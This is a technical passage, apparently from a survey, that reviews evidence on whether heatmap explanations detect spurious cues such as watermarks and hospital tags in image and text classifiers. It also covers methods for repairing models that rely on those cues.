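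Zhou and colleagues also criticise the usual way of checking heatmaps, which is to delete the highest-scoring features and see how much the output falls. If a model answers "yes" when either of two features is present, deleting one when both are present changes nothing, so the test wrongly treats it as unimportant. The 2016 test of the Fisher vector heatmaps worked this way, though replacing many regions in turn makes the problem less severe.

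In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted made-up words in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In another, the word counted only if a second one was also present, and in a third, the order of two words determined the label. Adding these examples to the original data made each dataset 20% larger. Models trained on the mixture got at least 99.7% of the test examples with planted words right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. Nothing else in those test examples predicted the label, so the models trained on the mixture must have used the planted words.

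Bastings and colleagues then counted how many of the k planted words were among the k highest-scoring words. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT.

The methods can rank the same word very differently. In one film review, a method gave the word "eastwood" the highest importance, two others gave it the lowest, and a fourth put it in between. Small choices within a method can also change the ranking. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each number, so the user has to combine several sensitivities into one score per word. If one word has sensitivities of 3 and −3 and another has 1 and 1, taking the mean ranks the second word higher (0 against 1), but taking the vector length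 ranks the first word higher (4.2 against 1.4).

Bastings and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a method by testing it on the type of shortcut one expects to find. This is sensible, but their measure only counts how often a method finds words that the model uses. It doesn't count false alarms, in which a method marks the same words in a model that ignores them.

### Heatmaps that mark a cue the model ignores

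Yang (2019) found in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that some attribution methods are more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important. Adebayo and colleagues later measured how serious this problem is for three planted cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and compared networks that relied on a cue with networks that didn't.

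The researchers used a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical, to compare the heatmaps that four methods produced for tagged pictures with one that marks only the tag, the ideal for a network that relies on it:

| Method | Hands: network uses tag | Hands: network ignores tag | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
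| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The first and third columns of numbers are less encouraging when compared with the columns beside them. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient heatmaps were slightly closer to the pattern expected if only the tag mattered when the network ignored the tag than when it used it. The methods did better on the hand X-rays, but a person looking at one heatmap would still struggle to tell which of the two networks it came from. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

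### Cats, dogs and a watermark without information

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined false alarms with watermarks in particular. They trained small networks to tell cats from dogs, using a light, translucent logo with lettering near the top of the picture. There were three training conditions:

- **Confounded:** 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had the watermark.
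- **Balanced:** half of the pictures of each animal had it.
- **No watermark:** none of the pictures had it.

They tested each network on new pictures from all three conditions. The table gives the AUC (or AUROC) in per cent:

| Training condition | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

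The confounded networks had learned a shortcut, since their AUC fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark stopped being informative. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three tests. If heatmaps show what a model learned, they should highlight the watermark much more strongly for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones.

To check this, Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every pixel's score and compared the watermarked area with the whole picture:

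ratio = (average importance of the watermark's pixels) / (average importance of all pixels)

A ratio of 1 means that the watermark got no special attention. The networks' average ratios on watermarked pictures, taking cats and dogs together, were:

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
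| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The watermark got about twice the average importance in every condition, and the most in networks trained on images without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any network, gave the watermark 1.7 times the average importance.

Clark and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains. Across all three conditions, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. This small difference was statistically clear because there were so many pictures, but it is little help to someone looking at a single heatmap.

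### Turning the colours round

The watermark was both bright and full of sharp edges. To separate these properties, the researchers reversed the colour coding so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. They trained new networks on the recoded pictures, which contain the same information, and the AUCs hardly changed.

The heatmaps did change. With Gradient SHAP and the ε rule, the watermarked area now got less importance when a watermark was present than when it was absent, however the researchers had trained the network. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave the watermark extra importance, as the edge filter did.

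A classifier that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results shows why the coding matters. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference picture, like the basic LRP rule, gives pixel i the score wᵢxᵢ. A bright pixel with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2 gets 1.8. If we reverse the coding, the value becomes 0.1, and the weight has to become −2 for the classifier to behave as before. The pixel's score is then −0.2, a ninth of its former size, although the picture and the classifier's behaviour haven't changed.

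These methods effectively measure a pixel's contribution relative to a pixel coded as zero. This comparison is legitimate, but few people looking at a heatmap would realise that the result depends on whether zero means black or white.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues made whole pictures of animals and vehicles darker or brighter. For networks that had learned brightness as a cue, AUC fell from 97% to 64% when brightness stopped being informative. Yet every method except deconvolution, four of the five, gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had learned.

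### What the networks may have done with the watermark

Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mainly reflect the conspicuous parts of a test picture and depend little on what the model learned. The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is good evidence for this. The high ratios for networks trained without watermarks are weaker evidence, because the unfamiliar logo made those networks perform worse. Their AUC was 90% on unmarked pictures but 87% when half the pictures had the logo. A heatmap that marks the logo may therefore correctly show that it affected the output, even though the network never learned to associate it with dogs.

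A balanced network may also have a good reason to use the watermark. Suppose one number, x₁, is the sum of a useful signal and the watermark's brightness, and another, x₂, is the watermark's brightness alone. Then

x₁ − x₂ = signal

The best classifier gives x₂ a large negative weight, although x₂ contains no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. If a heatmap highlights x₂, it correctly shows that the model uses the feature. But an engineer who concluded that the model had a shortcut would be wrong, and trying to remove the supposed shortcut could make the model worse.

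Taking absolute values also discarded information that might distinguish the networks. We would expect the watermark to count consistently towards "dog" in a confounded network, whereas in a balanced one some of the watermark's pixels may count for "dog" and others against it. The average absolute value can be the same for both networks, even though the average signed value would differ.

The study used one type of small network and a large watermark, whose visible pixels covered about 12% of the picture. The watermark was only a moderately reliable cue, since a fifth of the cats also had it. The results may not apply to a small tag that appears on only one kind of picture. Still, they make it unsafe to treat a bright watermark in a heatmap as evidence that a model relies on it.

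### Does the horse study escape the objection?

Clark and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the 2019 horse study by Lapuschkin and colleagues. But that study also cut out the tag and pasted it onto a picture of a car, which showed that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag, whether or not the heatmaps are good evidence of this.

The study also included a deep network that didn't rely on the tag. Its heatmap marked the horse and rider instead of the tag, which is some evidence that heatmaps don't just mark any conspicuous watermark. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the researchers used a version of the ε rule for the step from local descriptors to Fisher vectors and the αβ rule for the deep network. These two rules gave opposite results when Clark and colleagues reversed the colours.

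The choice of rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the αβ rule marked watermarks at least as strongly as any other method in the cat and dog experiment. The tag may have been too faint in the deep network's smaller pictures. Clark and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, not Fisher vector classifiers. Researchers could settle the question by training two Fisher vector classifiers, one on the original pictures and one on a collection with the tag on every kind of object, and comparing their heatmaps using the same rule.

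### Segment attribution tables

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, combined heatmaps with named parts of pictures. For each part, they averaged the pixel scores and only then took the absolute value:

importance of a part = |(sum of the scores of its pixels) / (number of its pixels)|

Scores with opposite signs therefore cancel. If half the pixels in a watermark score 3 and the other half score −3, this measure gives 0. Clark and colleagues used the average of the absolute values, which would give 3. A segment attribution table ranks the parts of each picture by importance and averages the ranks over many pictures, so it can find a watermark whose position varies between pictures.

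Hinns and Martens planted watermarks on pictures of zebras, in a random corner and with varying text. They trained networks with different shares of the zebra pictures marked, then computed heatmaps for every network on the same marked test pictures. The watermark stood out clearly in the tables once at least 15% of the zebra pictures in the training data carried one. At 25%, the watermark's average rank among the image parts was about 2.3, and it rose towards 1.5 as the share increased further.

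This partly answers Clark and colleagues' objection. The test pictures were the same for every network, so their conspicuous edges can't explain why the watermark became more important as training changed. The heatmaps must reflect something about the networks, at least after this averaging.

But more watermarks in training made the mark both more familiar to the network and more useful for finding zebras. Familiarity seems an unlikely explanation, since the balanced networks in the cat and dog experiment gave the watermark less importance than the networks that had never seen one. But the two studies used different rules, watermarks and measures, so we can't be sure. To check, Hinns and Martens would need to train another network with watermarks on equal shares of the horses and zebras. If the watermark then ranked low, the tables would have passed the test that the heatmaps failed.

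They also report that the tables revealed the shortcut earlier than accuracy did. When 25% of the training zebras had watermarks, adding watermarks to the test pictures changed accuracy by only 3.6 points. But this test was easy for a model with a shortcut. A network that had learned only the watermark classified every picture in the marked test set correctly, so the horses in that set can't have had watermarks. The marks could therefore only help the network, and one that already recognised most zebras had little room to improve. Pasting watermarks onto horses would probably have exposed the shortcut sooner.

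As with the counterfactual frequency tables, the researchers put "watermark" on the list of parts to look for. Their results show that explanations can measure the influence of a suspected cue, but not that explanations would have led anyone to suspect it.

### When nobody suspects the cue

Adebayo and colleagues tested the harder case, where the cue is unknown, in two ways. They first compared the heatmaps of a clean network with those of one that relied on a cue, using only pictures without the cue. If the heatmaps look alike, an engineer gets no warning. For the tag, similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag, but by their own rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is only weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ, though not necessarily in a way that would suggest a tag.

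The test is also stricter than many real audits. In the PASCAL VOC collection, a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so someone who looked through enough heatmaps would eventually come to a tagged picture.

The second test asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and the median answers were:

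| Explanation shown | No warning: clean model | No warning: model using a cue | Warning: clean model | Warning: model using a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the people who saw TCAV results did so with one. Among unwarned participants, those who saw heatmaps or TCAV results gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 on a five-point scale, compared with 4 from those who saw no explanation. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful, but these medians are too coarse to show how much, and an engineer who answers 3 might still release the model.

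In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the similarity measure is hard to interpret. In a toy example, they compared heatmaps that perfectly marked the model's evidence with heatmaps of pure noise. On pictures without the cue, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was 0.991 for the perfect heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, so the measure hardly distinguished the best possible explanation from a useless one.

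Instead, they trained a second classifier to judge from an explanation whether the model behind it relied on a cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't, and kept 30 of each for the test. On simple computer-generated pictures of coloured 3D shapes, heatmaps let the classifier identify the faulty models 99% to 100% of the time. On flat shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the cue was a small square in the corner, the classifier reached 100% on the 3D shapes even with heatmaps of pictures that lacked the square and belonged to unrelated classes. The researchers could see nothing in those heatmaps that showed the model relied on the square.

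So heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that people don't notice. But the classifier was trained on 140 labeled models, half of which had the cue it was meant to detect. An engineer with one suspicious model and no list of possible cues has no such training data. To show that the method can detect unknown cues, researchers would have to train the classifier on some types of cue and test it on others.

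### Reading the model's internal features

TCAV, the method that helped the warned participants, uses the network's internal features instead of scoring pixels. The user collects example pictures of a concept, such as hospital tags, and the method finds the direction in those features that separates the examples from other pictures. It then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. In Adebayo and colleagues' trials, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It struggled to detect reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it explicitly.

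TCAV can only test concepts that the user supplies. When Adebayo and colleagues gave it only ordinary medical concepts, its results for the clean and faulty networks were too similar to tell apart.

Cardozo and colleagues tested a different method, which extracts predefined concepts from a network's internal features. Their second classifier used these concepts to identify faulty models, and was right only 57% to 74% of the time. On pictures without the cue, where an engineer would most need help, it was right 53% to 65% of the time.

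## Attempts to repair a model after the cue is found

Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag, but they didn't correct it. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, argued that researchers should repair such models, because collecting new data without the cue often takes too much time and money. Researchers can do this in several ways, some of which don't use explanations.

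### Debugging by explanation

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Explain some of the model's answers.
2. Form a hypothesis about the cue.
3. Change the cue in some inputs to test the hypothesis.
4. Repair the model.
5. Test it again on data where the cue no longer helps.

Explanations such as heatmaps are most useful at the start, when nobody knows what to look for, as with the padding around the aeroplanes. But heatmaps did poorly in several trials with planted cues, and word counts and separate scores for each hospital have also exposed cues, so engineers should try those checks too.

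A correct heatmap can still lead an engineer to the wrong hypothesis about what a network learned. Anders and colleagues found a group of round-cornered pictures of stoles. The corners look like an obvious artefact, but every picture also shows the same person in the same blue stole, so the network may have learned the corners or the repeated subject. Rounding the corners of other pictures would test whether the network relies on them, even if the engineer had no other explanation in mind.

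Explanations can save some work during the repair. Anders and colleagues grouped similar heatmaps to list the pictures that contain an artefact. If the artefact is a visible watermark, a person could also list them by hand.

A successful repair should lower a model's score on a same-source test, because the model no longer benefits from the cue. But as Anders and colleagues point out, the score would also fall if the repair had damaged the model. A shifted test can distinguish between these cases. To build one, an engineer has to know the cue but doesn't need to explain the model's answers.

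### Changing the training data

The simplest repair is to delete every picture that has the cue and train the model again. For the horse classifier, this would remove a fifth of the horse pictures.

Schramowski and colleagues added training examples. A person looks at an explanation of the model's prediction and marks the parts of the picture that shouldn't matter. For each marked part, a program makes c copies of the picture with the same label but different content in that part, such as random values. The cue then becomes a less reliable guide to the label.

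One test of this method used small pictures of clothing with planted decoy pixels. A network trained without corrections classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised accuracy to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. A program stood in for the person and marked every decoy correctly, so these results show what perfect feedback can achieve.

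*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make more realistic examples. The generator edits a picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, who can be a person or a program, then decides whether the edit changed anything that matters.

In one experiment, the task was to recognise smiling faces, and a copyright tag in the corner was usually more visible when the person smiled. The generator could change the model's answer from "smiling" to "not smiling" just by fading the tag. The teacher would label the edited picture "smiling", because the person was still smiling, and the picture would join the training data with that label.

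The researchers measured average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for smiling and serious faces with and without the tag. A classifier that used only the tag would get two of these four groups right and the other two wrong, for an average of 50%. The original classifier scored 51.3%, so it seems to have used little besides the tag. After the repair it scored 79.6%.

In most of the experiments, including this one, the teacher was another network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it directly instead of repairing the faulty one. A human teacher also improved a classifier of simple squares, which is better evidence that the method would help in practice. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so the improvement must come from the feedback and not just from more pictures.

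The method also depends heavily on which generator it uses. On a harder version of the squares task, the researchers' generator raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%, while an older generator left it at 51.1%.

### Penalising sensitivity to the cue

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, left the pictures unchanged and added a penalty to the loss:

L = Σₙ [ −Σₖ yₙₖ ln ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂(Σₖ ln ŷₙₖ)/∂x_nd)² ] + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

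Here yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class. The first term rewards correct answers, and the last keeps the model's weights θ small. The middle term is the new penalty. A person sets A_nd to 1 for each pixel d that should not matter in example n, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the output changes when the pixel changes slightly, so this term penalizes the model for being sensitive to the marked pixels.

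In the cow and camel classifier, if p is the probability of "cow", the derivative for the background is w₂(1 − 2p), and the penalty is

λ₁ w₂² (1 − 2p)²

The classifier can reduce this by keeping p close to one half, but that makes the first term worse. Shrinking w₂ and relying on the animal's shape works better.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade was 255 − 25y for digit y in training, but random in the test. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training digits right but only 55% of the test digits. They report that the penalty overcame this problem.

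The penalty doesn't require marks on every example. In another experiment, networks could label small pictures of coloured pixels correctly using a rule about either the corners or the top row, and they always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 5% of the examples made the network switch to the top-row rule. As few as 50 marked examples were enough when every training step included some of them.

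Ross and colleagues also found the second rule without marking any pixels in advance. They trained one network, marked the pixels it was most sensitive to as irrelevant, and trained another. A third network, barred from using either rule, did no better than guessing. This procedure could help when nobody suspects a cue, because it produces several accurate models that use different evidence, but an expert still has to judge which one uses the right evidence.

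Schramowski and colleagues applied a version of the penalty to a network that had to tell healthy discs of sugar beet leaf from discs infected with a fungus. Heatmaps suggested that the network was using the agar, the jelly on which the discs lay. For this task, the researchers penalised sensitivity in the network's last convolutional layer instead of in the pixels.

On hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs, the repair lowered accuracy on the usual test from 99% to 95%. The researchers then replaced the background in the test images with a uniform value. When this value was the average of the whole training images, the original network scored 50%, the same as guessing, and the repaired one scored 82%. When it was the average of the background alone, the original network scored 81% and the repaired one 87%.

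The repair helped by 32 points in one test and 6 in the other. A background with the average colour of leaf and agar may have been so unfamiliar that the original network made errors unrelated to the shortcut, so the smaller gain is probably a better measure of the repair's effect. On ordinary colour images, the penalty didn't fully stop the network from using the background.

### Removing a direction inside the network

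Anders and colleagues call their approach Class Artifact Compensation. One version needs no further training of the network:

1. Collect pictures of one class with the artefact and pictures of the same class without it.
2. Run them through the network as far as a chosen layer, and record the layer's output a for each picture.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v that represents the artefact.
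4. Calculate z, the average output for the pictures without the artefact.
5. Insert a step after the chosen layer that replaces a with

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

The last step sets the component of a along v to the value typical of clean pictures. It leaves the components at right angles to v unchanged, so it works well only if the network represents everything useful in those directions.

The other version adds the artefact to examples of every class and continues training, so the artefact no longer indicates one label. The researchers tested this on networks that had learned to associate a colour with one handwritten digit. All of them got about 99% of the digits right on an ordinary test, but some got only 10% when every digit had that colour. After the extra training, they did almost as well on the coloured digits as on the ordinary ones.

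The ImageNet experiments compared each repaired network with a control network that had the same amount of extra training on unaltered pictures. The repair clearly helped with the Chinese lettering on cartons. On pictures with the jigsaw pattern, the control network's accuracy collapsed, while the repaired network got about half right. The improvement was slight for mannequin heads on pictures of stoles. None of the repairs visibly lowered accuracy on the original pictures.

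The tests of the version without training are harder to interpret. To imitate the mannequin heads, Anders and colleagues added the direction v to the network's internal output for pictures of other things. At one layer, this lowered the average score for the right class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. The repair returned the scores to 0.87 and 0.11. But the repair removes the same direction that the test adds, so the scores would recover even if v represented something other than mannequin heads. The researchers recognise this and use heatmaps to check what v represents, so the doubts about heatmaps apply here too.

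### Balancing the groups

If we know which training pictures have the cue, we can make a model rely on it less without any explanation. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) divides the data into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes less compute than retraining the whole network. It keeps the network's internal features and retrains only the last layer, giving more weight to the rare groups.

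The cow example shows why balancing works. When 10% of the pictures were exceptions, the first training step gave the background a weight of 1.2. If we make the exceptions count as much as the typical pictures, it becomes

½ (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3) = 0

The two groups continue to cancel out in later steps, so the classifier uses only the shape.

Reweighting requires exceptions in the data. No picture in the horse collection shows a tag without a horse, so there are no tagged cars to give more weight to. An engineer would have to create some by pasting the tag into car pictures, or delete the tag from the horse pictures.

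Bender and colleagues compared the main repairs on 1,000 training examples per task. One task was the smiling faces with the copyright tag. The other was to detect cancer in tissue images, where the hospital was the cue. The table shows average group accuracy:

| Method | Smiling faces, copyright tag | Cancer, hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Group DRO | 56.3% | 72.6% |
| DFR | 53.0% | 71.9% |
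| Removing a direction | 65.9% | 72.1% |
| Penalising sensitivity to a direction | 68.7% | 81.3% |
| Generated counterexamples | 79.6% | 78.7% |

Bender and colleagues say that their method was at a disadvantage because all the others received perfect labels for the cue. But its teacher model was trained on data without the spurious correlation, which helps at least as much as perfect labels. The comparison suggests that balancing works poorly when the rare groups contain few examples. In the smiling task, balancing was barely better than no repair.

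### Text classifiers

In text, people can often judge a model's internal features by reading the phrases that activate them. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn et al., 2020) displayed each feature of a text classifier as a word cloud of these phrases. People switched off the features that looked irrelevant to the task, and the researchers then retrained the last layer. In a classifier that distinguished surgeons from nurses, switching off features related to gender reduced the differences in error rates between men and women.

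Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied a similar idea to a small language model. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, and it relied mostly on gender. They split the model's internal activity into many narrower features, found those that most influenced the classifier, and switched off the ones that seemed to be about gender. The classifier then did much better on biographies with a balanced mix of men and women. After retraining on the same biased data, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

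Group balancing can't make this repair, because the training data contained no male nurses or female professors. The result is therefore one of the better arguments for using explanations in a repair. But the researchers knew gender was the unwanted cue when they judged the features, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have noticed a cue they weren't expecting.

### Vision-language models

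*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a related repair to models that answer questions about pictures, including LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5. These models often report an object that isn't there if it usually appears in that kind of scene.

In the most successful version, a language model suggests what tends to appear with an object, and a detector looks for it in photographs. The researchers then form a set to retain, which shows the object without its usual surroundings, and a set to forget, which shows the surroundings without the object. Training keeps the answer "yes" likely for the first set. For the second, it adds a penalty proportional to

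ln(1 + (P_new("yes") / P_old("yes"))^β)

Here P_old is the probability the original model gave, and β is a constant. As the model becomes less likely to answer "yes", the penalty approaches zero, so training does little to lower that likelihood further.

The researchers tested the models on held-out photographs, divided into four groups by whether the object and its usual surroundings were present. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6, from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would give 50%, so the repaired models are still unreliable in their worst group. In another test, where the object was absent but its usual surroundings remained, false reports of the object fell from 56–65% to 12–23%.

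Some of the improvement may come from practice with yes-or-no questions. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture, LLaVA-1.6 recognised 54.5% of the objects that were there before the repair and 96.2% after it, though the repair's main aim was to prevent false reports. Comparing the repaired model with a control trained on the same kind of questions about ordinary photographs would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the shortcut.

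The repair seems to introduce few new mistakes. On 2,400 questions from MM-SpuBench, a test of spurious cues, the repaired LLaVA-1.6 corrected 464 wrong answers and missed 18 questions it had previously answered correctly. These counts correspond to an accuracy of 78.3%, but the paper also gives 71.9% for what appears to be the same repair, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

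Most of these experiments had one known cue. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study what happens with two. In this set of pictures, a network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The two cues are the background and another object to the right of the car. For each kind of car, the background fits the label in 95% of the training pictures, for example an alley behind a sedan. The object fits equally often, for example a fire hydrant beside a sedan or a cow beside a truck. The two cues vary independently, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures.

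The researchers report how far accuracy falls when one or both cues are misleading. Subtracting these drops from each method's accuracy on a same-source test gives the last three columns:

| Training method | Cue labels used in training | Same-source test | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
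| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| DFR | Background | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

When Group DRO balanced only the background, the network did better on misleading backgrounds but much worse on misleading objects. Balancing only the object had the opposite effect. DFR showed the same pattern, though more weakly.

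This is probably because the object still fits the label in 95% of the pictures with an unusual background. Giving those pictures more weight makes the background less useful, but it doesn't discourage the network from using the object. The one-sided repairs still raised accuracy from 28% to about 40% when both cues were misleading.

Some methods guess the labels from the mistakes of a briefly trained network instead of requiring them. These methods have a similar problem, because networks learn the two cues at different times. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL is a method of this type. With guesses from the first pass, its accuracy was 71% when the object was misleading. With guesses from the second, its accuracy was 74% when the background was misleading.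 Both are well below the accuracy of standard training.

Spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs and comes from the work on gradient starvation, did not have this side effect. It raised accuracy to 94% when the object was misleading and to 61% when both the object and the background were. Accuracy stayed at 82% when only the background was misleading.

Li and colleagues also report the trade-off on ImageNet, where it is much smaller. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures so that the model would rely less on texture. Adding a watermark then lowered its accuracy by 25.9 points, up from 25.4 before retraining. The watermark's effect on carton recognition rose from a gain of 30 points to 36, a difference of only three pictures out of 50. I would therefore base the warning about multiple shortcuts mainly on UrbanCars, where the researchers made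 both cues strong.

Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several last layers on the same internal features. One learns from the original pictures, and each of the others learns from pictures with one kind of cue altered. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration d a new picture resembles, and the method weights the layers' scores accordingly:

score(y | x) = Σ_d P(d | x) · score_d(y | x)

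On ImageNet, this repair reduced the accuracy drop from the watermark to 6.2 points and the watermark's boost to carton recognition to 10 points. The network also relied less on texture and background, and its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. When the researchers weighted every last layer equally, the watermark lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, so choosing between the layers matters.

The method doesn't need a cue label for each picture, but the engineer has to know every kind of cue in advance and be able to alter it. The watermark test also favours the method, because one of the layers was trained on pictures with added watermarks. The results don't show how it would handle an unlisted cue.

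### Repairs that remove useful information

Li and colleagues also tried cutting every group in UrbanCars to the size of the smallest. This balanced both cues but kept only about 1% of the training pictures. Accuracy on the same-source test fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

Removing a direction can do damage in a less obvious way. Suppose the cow classifier has weights of 0.1 for shape and 0.3 for background. If v points exactly along the background, the repair changes the weights to (0.1, 0), and the classifier recognises a cow on sand. But suppose the pictures used to find v also differ in shape, so that v = (0.6, 0.8). With z = 0, the new weights are

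w − v(vᵀw) = (0.1, 0.3) − 0.30 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.08, 0.06)

The shape now counts against the right answer, and the classifier still mislabels a cow on sand. The blue stole caused similar confusion. The repair meant for the rounded corners, at a late layer, mainly reduced the relevance of the stole itself.

A cue can also be partly relevant, like the word "not" in a sentence. Bender and colleagues repaired a classifier that tells growing ovarian follicles from resting ones, which haven't started to grow. Biologists distinguish the two by their cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and size alone would correctly classify 82% of the collection. The repair raised average group accuracy from 65.9% to 83.9%, but this measure gives small growing follicles the same weight as small resting ones, which are almost seven times as common. Whether ignoring size is an improvement depends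 on how often size and cell layers will disagree in use.

In other cases, the model should use the feature, but differently. Ross and colleagues describe a model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. The patients with asthma had done well because they received better care, even though their medical risk was higher. A penalty on the asthma feature would make the model ignore asthma, but doctors would want asthma to raise the estimated risk.

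### A cleaner heatmap without a change in behaviour

A repair can change a model's heatmaps without changing its answers much. After Anders and colleagues retrained their network to ignore the watermark in pictures of garbage trucks, the heatmaps consistently showed the watermark as less relevant, but accuracy on watermarked pictures hardly improved. The watermark had done little harm before the repair, so there may have been little to correct.

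Schramowski and colleagues repaired a classifier that used the PASCAL VOC horse tag. After the repair, the heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, but accuracy on five classes fell from 78% to 73%. Losing the tag probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If a fifth of the test pictures showed horses and a fifth of those had the tag, missing every tagged horse would lower accuracy by only 4 points. The penalty used in the repair may also have made the network worse at recognising other things.

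The heatmaps are also weak evidence that the repair worked, because the penalty directly reduces the sensitivity they display. Suppose a network's "horse" score rises steeply as a tag's brightness goes from 0 to 0.2 and then stays level. At a brightness of 0.8, the derivative is zero, so the penalty is zero and a heatmap based on derivatives shows nothing at the tag, even though removing the tag would still lower the score.

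Anders and colleagues warn that penalties on explanations are not guaranteed to correct a model's behavior. They cite work in which researchers manipulated models to produce arbitrary heatmaps without changing the models' predictions. A better test of the repaired horse classifier would be to delete the tag from horse pictures and paste it onto pictures of cars, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the original classifier.
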